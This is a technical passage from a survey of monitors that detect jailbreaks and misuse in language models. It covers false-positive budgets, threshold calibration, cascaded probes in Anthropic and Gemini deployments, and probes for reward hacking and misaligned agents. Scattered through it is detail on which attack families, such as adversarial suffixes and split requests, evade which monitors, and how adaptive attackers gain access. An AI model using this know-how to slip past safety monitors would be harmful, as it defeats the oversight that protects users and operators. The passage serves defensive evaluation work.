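Real scores can be much less favorable. Suppose 98 of 100 benign prompts score 1, the other two score 10, and every attack scores 6. The AUROC is 0.98. With a 2% budget the monitor catches every attack, but with a 1% budget the threshold has to rise to 10 and it catches none. Similarly, one monitor in Gao's agent tests had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts at a task, but with a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction.

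Detection falls faster for some detectors than for others as the false-positive budget tightens. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measured this for several text-reading monitors. A model trained to classify harmful text detected 44.1% of failures at 2% false positives, 38.8% at 1% and 33.7% at 0.5%. At the same three rates, a score based on another model's uncertainty detected 28.4%, 10.3% and 0%.

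Researchers in other areas of computer security have faced the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) studies attacks that infer whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It recommends reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate as low as 0.1% or 0.001%, with a logarithmic plot that makes results at such low rates visible.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

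Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts and detects 41.6% of attacks, the highest average detection rate that Tehabsim and colleagues found for any activation- or gradient-based detector at that false-positive rate. The monitor catches 416 attacks but also flags about 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so only about 4% of its 10,406 alarms are real attacks.

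In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The operator can lower a given monitor's false-positive rate only by raising the threshold, and some attacks that scored above the old threshold will fall below the new one. Under the normal-curve model, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower detection from 41.6% to about 16%. The monitor would then catch roughly 165 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms would be real, compared with 29% if detection had stayed at 41.6%.

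*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about monitors for computer break-ins. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. A monitor that caught all 20 would still need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also expected security staff to soon learn to ignore a monitor that was usually wrong.

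The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1.75% of 10,166 prompts sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna were labelled as jailbreaks. At that rate, 43% of the alarms in the first example would be real. The rate in an ordinary product is probably lower, because a research demonstration probably attracts more people who want to test a chatbot, and the researchers added prompts to enrich the test set. Production services have published some flag rates, but these count alarms rather than attacks.

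*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be real, and if 0.1% were, only 0.4% would be. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard benign ones, so on a service with many hard cases, an even smaller share of its alarms would be real.

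Whether 4% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking 10,000 users to stop 416 attacks would be hard to justify, but running a more resource-intensive check on 1% of traffic might add little overhead.

The operator can also choose the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error directly. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimized a weighted sum of the false-positive and miss rates on validation data, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary benign prompts, including real user traffic with personal details removed. To see what such weights imply, let c_F be the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost per prompt is

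(1 − π) × c_F × false-positive rate + π × c_M × miss rate

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, weighting the miss rate and the false-positive rate equally means counting a missed attack as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Giving the false-positive rate ten times the weight lowers this to about 100.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks every turn of a conversation. If each of n checks has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, a benign conversation sets off at least one alarm with probability

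1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of p = 1% per message and n = 20 turns, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 18% if errors are independent. Errors within a conversation rarely are, and Gao notes that the true figure can lie anywhere between p and np, here 1% and 20%. An operator can avoid guessing by calibrating the threshold on whole conversations, using the highest score in each. This requires more data, because 10,000 messages from 500 conversations then count as only 500 examples.

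### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on curated prompts keeps the same false-positive rate on real traffic. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, twelve families of published jailbreaks and four detectors based on a model's internal computations. One was a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. The others were MTK, which compares a prompt with reference prompts at each layer; GradSafe, which uses gradients; and HiddenDetect, which detects signs of refusal in the activations.

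They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, then measured how many benign prompts it flagged in ToxicChat and in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Finally, they set a new threshold using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on other ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

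| Model | ToxicChat false positives, Dolly threshold | WildChat false positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

On Llama-2, a developer who tested only on curated prompts would report 95% detection at a 5% false positive rate. On real traffic, the same threshold would flag about 20% of benign prompts. Adjusting the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 5% would cut detection to about 70%.

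The gap seems to arise mainly because Dolly prompts get lower scores than prompts from real traffic, which makes the threshold too low. This is expected for the linear probe, since 300 of its 800 benign training prompts also came from Dolly. The small calibration set cannot explain the gap. With 200 prompts, chance could push the measured rate to about 9%, but all the rates in the table are well above that. For MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave fewer false alarms than those set on Dolly.

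Thresholds transferred better, though still imperfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, so an operator without access to its own traffic would do better to calibrate on another service's real prompts than on curated instructions.

A threshold calibrated on difficult prompts can still produce many false alarms on other kinds of traffic. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) calibrated a linear probe on harmless prompts with alarming words, setting the threshold so that the probe flagged as many of them as the model refused. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the model refused only 4% of them. The calibration set has to resemble the whole mix of traffic, including unusual prompts.

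### When a model update moves the scores

A model update can make the old threshold wrong even when AUROC barely changes, as with the distilled models that Tsatsos tested. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept linear probes and their 1% thresholds fixed while replacing the model. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by more than half in one.

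In the largest change, from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations would produce this increase in false positives. If attack scores rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, because the ranking of attacks and benign prompts would stay the same. In the one case where false positives fell, detection also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who checked only AUROC would have missed this drop in detection.

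An operator who has kept the calibration prompts can correct the threshold by running them through the new model and recomputing the quantile. When Shire and Kim did this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%, in all nine combinations they tested. Recalibrating requires no new labels, but it doesn't improve the probe, whose detection rate at the corrected threshold was 35% to 72%.

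### Uneven detection across attack families

Tehabsim and colleagues report low average detection rates for the linear probe at a 1% budget, with thresholds set on real prompts. The third column gives the rate that the normal-curve model predicts from the AUROC.

| Model | Mean AUROC | Predicted detection at 1% | Measured detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 50% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 44% | 42% |
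| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 26% | 29% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 27% | 19% |

The predictions are rough because both the AUROC and the detection rate are averages over families that differ widely. They still suggest that the low average detection rates are largely to be expected from these AUROCs at such a strict threshold. The other three internal detectors did no better overall, averaging between 1% and 37%.

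The differences between families are harder to anticipate. The next table shows how often MTK detected five of them at a 5% budget.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Translation into a less common language | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| Automatically evolved templates | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| Request split into parts | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
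| Rewriting by another language model | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |

The AUROC was at least 0.85 in all 20 of these cases, including those where MTK caught almost nothing. An average would also hide that an attacker could choose the family with the worst coverage.

Some of the extreme values occur because an attack's scores are bunched together. On Llama-2, detection of the suffix attacks jumped from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The single request these prompts share probably doesn't explain the bunching, because the 850-request set described earlier gave nearly the same detection rates on all four models. Adding the suffix made harmful requests much harder to detect, since MTK detected 94% of the requests in that set on Llama-2 and 97% on Llama-3 without it.

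The linear probe caught none of the original suffix attacks at a 1% budget on any model. On Llama-3 it also ranked them poorly, with an AUROC of 0.586, so no threshold would have helped much. On Mistral the AUROC was 0.968 and detection rose to 47% at a 5% budget, so the strict threshold explains much of the failure at 1%.

A perplexity filter did much better on this family. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and suffixes of this kind often look like gibberish. With false positives limited to 1%, the filter caught every suffix attack on three models and 25% on Vicuna, but it averaged only 9% to 17% over all twelve families. An operator could combine the filter with the activation monitor, provided that their joint false-positive rate stays within the limit.

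### How reference examples change what a detector catches

Tehabsim and colleagues also examined whether the prompts used to build a detector affect which attacks it catches. MTK suits this experiment because it keeps an explicit bank of 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks these by distance from the new prompt and records the order in which benign and harmful ones appear. A second component learns the usual pattern for benign prompts and flags prompts that deviate from it.

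The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts resembling the suffix attack, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold to a 5% budget each time. The table gives detection rates averaged over three versions of each bank.

| Model | Suffix attack: original bank | Control | Suffix-like references | Other 11 families: original bank | Control | Suffix-like references |
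|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references made the suffix attack fully detectable but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of the suffix attack also improved. Detection of the other families fell, but not clearly because of the new references, since the control lowered it just as much. On Mistral, the suffix attack became slightly harder to detect and the other families went almost undetected. MTK flags unusual patterns instead of measuring harmfulness directly, which may be why adding relevant examples can have unpredictable effects.

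The random choice of references also matters. When the researchers redrew only the reference bank for Mistral, detection of the suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100%. They also reran MTK's released code with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. The code's preset seeds ranked first or second by average AUROC on every model, so results from those seeds alone are probably close to the best case.

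No one ran the same experiment on the linear probe, but a similar trade-off follows from how an axis is fitted. Suppose a difference-of-means axis w separates a familiar attack family from benign prompts. If a new family with average activation μ_new makes up a share q of the attack prompts, the axis becomes

w′ = (1 − q)w + q(μ_new − μ₀)

Suppose each family's average lies three standard deviations from the benign average, the two families lie in perpendicular directions, and every group has the same spread in all directions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the original axis detects 75% of the familiar family and 1% of the new one. Setting q to one third changes these rates to 64% and 16%. Detection of the familiar family would fall less if both families moved activations in similar directions, as did many of the jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues studied.

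### What a useful evaluation reports

These results suggest that AUROC should only supplement a monitor's headline figures. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate on traffic like the deployed system's, and the detection rate for each attack family at a stated false-positive rate, preferably 1%. They also recommend repeating the evaluation with several sets of reference examples. For a linear probe, this means refitting the axis on different samples of training prompts and reporting the range of results.

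Comparisons between monitors should use the same false-positive rate, since a monitor can always catch more attacks by flagging more prompts. Mishra and colleagues also compared monitors with the model's own refusals, which happen without any added monitor. On deliberately reworded prompts, the 15 models they tested typically refused 32% of the harmful ones and about 4.5% of the benign ones. At the same false-positive rate, a linear probe reading the end of the user's message caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, about the same as refusals alone, and a classifier that used only the text caught 33%.

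The 15 models in that comparison include some from 2026, such as Gemma 4, which helps offset the age of the models in *Beyond AUROC*. That paper tested four small models from 2023 and 2024, so its exact rates may not apply to current systems. Some of its families are also small, with as few as 19 prompts.

Its detection rates count attack prompts whether or not they would have worked. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on. Many of the missed attacks might therefore have done little damage. But Luo and colleagues found that successful attacks tend to get lower harm scores than failed ones, so a monitor could miss the few that would do real damage.

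All the attacks were already public. This is somewhat realistic, because *WildChat* (2024) found that many of its users' jailbreak prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online. But determined attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor should evade it more often, so the detection rates are probably too high for them.

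## How deployed systems use linear probes

The linear probes in *Beyond AUROC* missed more than half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, which made them too unreliable to block users on their own. Companies mostly use such probes as the first stage of a cascade. The probe checks every conversation and passes the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of blocking them.

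### Why a noisy first stage is acceptable

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes and language models detect interactions in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their figures are therefore not detection rates for jailbreaks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes interactions and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone if false alarms directly affected users. If an alarm only triggers a further check, however, an operator could accept a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, at which the probe detects far more of these interactions.

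Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 under the normal-curve model. At a threshold that flags 10% of benign prompts, it detects 85% of attacks. A second classifier runs only on the flagged prompts. Suppose that, of these, it detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign prompts.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, strict threshold | 22% | 0.1% |
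| Second classifier alone | 95% | 1% |
| Cascade | 81% | 0.1% |

The cascade's detection rate is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, and its false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The real false-positive rate is probably higher, because benign prompts that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average for the second classifier too. The 15% of attacks that the probe misses never reach the second classifier, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

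The other benefit is cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, calculate the cost of a cascade as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute each stage uses on a prompt, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The formula omits harmful prompts because they are too rare to affect the total much. In the illustrative figures, a linear probe adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the main model, and a large separate classifier adds 25%. If the probe passes on 10% of prompts, the total added compute is 0.1 + 0.10 × 25 = 2.6%. If a small language model that adds 2% replaced the probe, the total would be 4.5%, with nearly half coming from the first stage.

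### Which prompts to pass on

Cunningham and colleagues tested several first stages on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which cost 0.6% as much as the main model. A better version scored each token separately and kept a moving average of the scores:

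mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁

The prompt's score is the highest value reached by a running average over its tokens. The latest four tokens make up about 94% of this average, so a short harmful passage can raise the score even in a long prompt. The probe's performance fell between that of two separate classifiers, which used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe that read the end of an added question about biological harm also fell in this range.

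Using the moving-average probe as the first stage and a full-size classifier as the second cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some two-stage cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes some benign prompts that the second would have flagged. The study did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

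This cascade sends every prompt that scores above a threshold to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues instead send the prompts about which the probe is least certain, which they take to be those with scores closest to the median. For these prompts, the system averages the probe's score with the language model's, and for the rest it uses the probe's score alone. The combination beat either monitor alone across a range of budgets, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

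That rule would not work on ordinary traffic. Half the examples in each of their test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, nearly all the prompts near the median are ordinary. Most attacks would score higher and never reach the language model.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds chosen on validation data. The cascade treats a prompt as benign if its probe score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts in between. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but a benign prompt that scores above the upper threshold is treated as an attack without a second check.

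### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models fine-tuned to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Some attackers got past it by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer.

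In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more computation. They then built a cascade around a linear probe to reduce the computation.

The probe reads every layer. If a token's activations at the L layers are h₁, h₂, …, h_L, joining them into one long vector and fitting a single set of weights gives the score

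z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

This is the same as having a separate axis at each layer and adding up the projection scores. Training fits all the axes together, so it also determines how much each layer counts, and nobody has to choose a best layer. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

A linear probe takes very little compute, even when it reads every layer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

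A single odd token can have a very high score, so the training averages each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 12 and the other 15 each score −4, the average is −3, and the probe still classifies the passage as harmless. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In deployment, a moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

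### Why a harmless opening should not be penalized

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an exchange while it is in progress. For example, two conversations might begin with the same question about laboratory glassware. In one, the user later asks for help with a chemical weapon, so the conversation is labeled "harmful", while the other stays on the subject of a school experiment.

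When a harmful and a harmless conversation share an opening, each token of that opening appears in training once with each label. If every token counts equally, the combined loss on such a token is −log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probe's estimated probability of harm. This loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so the probe would learn to give an innocent opening question a 50% chance of being harmful.

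Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how suspicious the probe currently finds it. For an exchange of T tokens, the loss is

ω₁₆ℓ₁₆ + ω₁₇ℓ₁₇ + … + ω_Tℓ_T, where ωₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / (e^(z̄₁₆) + … + e^(z̄_T))

The sum starts at token 16, where the first full window ends. The loss ℓₜ at one position is log(1 + e^(−z̄ₜ)) if the exchange is harmful and log(1 + e^(z̄ₜ)) if it is harmless. The full formula divides the scores by a constant before taking the exponentials. This constant controls how strongly the highest-scoring positions dominate, and it is set to 1.

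For example, suppose half of the positions in an exchange score −4 and the other half score 4.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with suspicious positions weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 2.02 | 4.02 |

The weighted loss hardly penalizes the low scores in the harmful exchange, which could come from its benign opening. It penalizes the high scores in the harmless exchange, which are false alarms, about twice as heavily as the equal-weight loss does. This suits a monitor that scores the reply as the model generates it, because one alarm is enough to stop the reply.

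Weighting positions by the absolute value of their scores would fail because the −4s in the opening would count as much as the 4s, and training would teach the probe to classify the opening as suspicious.

### Results on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier campaigns in which people had tried to extract weapons information. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better with both the averaging and the weighted loss than with either alone or neither.

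An attempt can also fail because the reply contains nothing harmful, so the 1.4% does not mean that the probe detected 98.6% of harmful replies. An attempt counted as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the reply, even after the model had written something harmful. Because the attacks were recorded, nobody had designed them to get past this probe.

The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. Its threshold was set on WildChat, which probably contains few such requests.

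### Combining the probe with a language model

A language-model classifier and a probe can correct each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe was trained on the same kind of data, so the lower correlation probably comes from its use of the main model's activations.

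Averaging the scores of two monitors can detect more attacks than using either alone, especially when their scores are less correlated. Suppose each monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the same variance for attacks and harmless prompts. Each monitor has an AUROC of 0.95, and the correlation between their scores within each group of prompts is ρ. Averaging the scores leaves the difference between the groups' means unchanged but multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ)/2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each monitor alone detects 22% of attacks, while the average detects 24% if ρ is 0.9 and 34% if ρ is 0.5.

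In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier reduced attack success well below what either achieved alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers helped only modestly, although it used more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the results for all the combinations look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

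The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the decision depends on

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A low score from the second classifier therefore doesn't always cancel a high score from the probe. If the probe's score is 6 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is still 1.5. A scientist whose harmless question gets a very high probe score could be refused even when the language model classifies it as safe.

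### What the cascade did on real traffic

Anthropic ran the system on production traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges would have been refused. These figures do not measure how many of the refused exchanges would have been real attacks.

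The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues evaluated, with the computation of the oldest set to 100.

| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

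The probe-based cascade uses roughly 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but it refuses slightly more traffic. Human testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the cascade than in the other three systems. All four systems have lower refusal rates than the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers.

The probe accounts for only part of the fortyfold reduction in compute. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software cut the exchange classifier's compute to about a third. Putting a small language model in front of it reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

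The remaining factor of eight came from replacing that small model with the probe. The small model processed all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of its cascade's computation. Removing it would lower the relative computation from 27.8 to about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic, instead of the old cascade's roughly 10%, would lower it further to about 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

### Gemini and million-token prompts

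The recorded exchanges in Anthropic's probe tests had at most 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software repositories, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on such long ones. Unlike Anthropic's probes, their probes for cyberattack requests use activations from a single layer of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only from the prompt, not the reply.

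Averaging a probe's token scores and taking the highest score both become much less reliable on very long prompts. A 90-token harmful request makes up 0.01% of the average over a 900,000-token prompt. If the probe instead uses the highest token score, and each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt to 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

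Kramár and colleagues tried these main designs:

- Linear probes took either the average token score or the highest value of a moving average, as in Anthropic's 2025 study.
- Attention probes passed each activation through a small neural network and learned how much weight to give each token.
- MultiMax probes also used a small network but took the highest token score for each of several learned axes and added these up.
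- Rolling attention probes computed an attention-weighted average within every 10-token window and took the highest one.

They also searched about 2,500 further designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Only one probe in the table had long prompts in its training data.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed |
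|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% |
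| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The linear probe with a moving average looks excellent at catching attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The validation data used to set the thresholds contained no long or multi-turn prompts, and the highest score in a prompt tends to rise with the prompt's length. A separate, higher threshold for long prompts might avoid some false alarms and would be simple to try, but it would also let more attacks through.

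Rolling attention handled long prompts well even though its training data contained none, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests. Averaging over a short window limits the effect of a single odd token, and taking the highest window keeps a short request from being averaged away in a long prompt. Anthropic's probe also averages over a short stretch of text. Rolling attention is not a linear probe, because it first passes the activations through a neural network, so its results are weak evidence of how well a single axis could perform.

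The design AlphaEvolve found did about equally well, and the difference was well within chance. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute.

No design was best at everything. Rolling attention missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires varied training data as well as a good architecture.

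Results on another concept also suggest that the best way to combine tokens depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging was among the three best methods for recognizing high-stakes interactions, probably because the evidence is spread throughout the text.

A few labelled examples from the service itself can also improve a probe's performance. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes trained on synthetic text had an average AUROC of 0.91 on other datasets. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Before this adjustment, the probes wrongly classified the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, and joking about a serious subject lowered the score. The tests left out examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so accuracy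 on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

For Gemini, a cascade that passed 8% of prompts from the rolling attention probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either monitor alone. At one setting, the cascade had a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage was worse than using Flash at every level of cost.

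Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. This shows that Google uses activation probes against misuse, but not that the deployed probe uses the rolling attention design or has the error rates in the table.

### Spending more computation on hard cases

A cascade need not involve a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add more complex terms only when its answer is uncertain. With x as the prompt's average activation, the score is

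s = b + w·x + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ + Q₅

Each added term projects the activation onto 64 further axes, raises the results to the k-th power and takes a weighted sum:

Qₖ = λ₁(u₁·x)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·x)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·x)ᵏ

Each term has its own axes u and weights λ. These terms can represent combinations that a linear probe cannot. Suppose a measures how dangerous a subject is and b how directly the user asks for instructions. A crime novel may have a high a, and a cake recipe a high b, but the worrying prompts are high in both. A linear probe can only add a and b, while the quadratic term can also represent their product, because (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab.

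Training fits the linear probe first, freezes it, and then fits one term at a time. The system can therefore stop after any term and still have a working classifier. If an operator sets the margin at 0.1, the system stops once the estimated probability of harm is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If the estimate is 0.4, the system computes the next term.

Oldfield and colleagues tested four models on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 88,000 prompts, many of them adversarial. The table gives F1 scores for the linear probe and the full polynomial, without early stopping.

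| Model | Linear probe | Full polynomial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These gains are small, though accuracy on particular kinds of harm rose by up to 10% on some models. The linear probes' F1 scores were 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on validation prompts taken from the training set. Differences between the datasets thus lowered accuracy far more than the extra terms raised it.

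With early stopping, the polynomial often performed about as well as the full version while using only slightly more computation on average than the linear probe. But even the full version uses far less computation than a language model uses on one token. It needs 257 projections per prompt, or about 2 million operations for an activation with 4,096 entries. In a larger cascade, the polynomial would be useful mainly for reducing how often the system calls a language model, which the study did not measure. It would also need a different way of combining tokens for long prompts, because it starts from the average activation.

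### Probes that watch the model's own behavior

Some monitoring in 2026 uses probes to look for misconduct by the model instead of misuse by the user. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic to catch misaligned models and agents that act without authorization. Activation probes are "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response. Like the cascades used against jailbreaks, the system starts with the monitor that needs the least compute.

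Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The company reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behavior and that its probes can detect it efficiently in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this is a vendor's assessment of its own method. A probe trained to detect cheating would need separate testing before anyone used it to detect jailbreaks.

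## What attackers who adapt can do to a linear monitor

Most detection rates reported so far come from tests with attackers who did not tailor their attacks to the monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls such attackers non-adaptive, even if they learn from the model's refusals. An adaptive attacker also uses knowledge of the monitor. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows and can observe.

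### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker can learn about the monitor |
|---|---|
| Published prompts only | Nothing |
| Repeated queries | Whether the service answers or refuses each request |
| Full access | The model's weights, the axis and the threshold |

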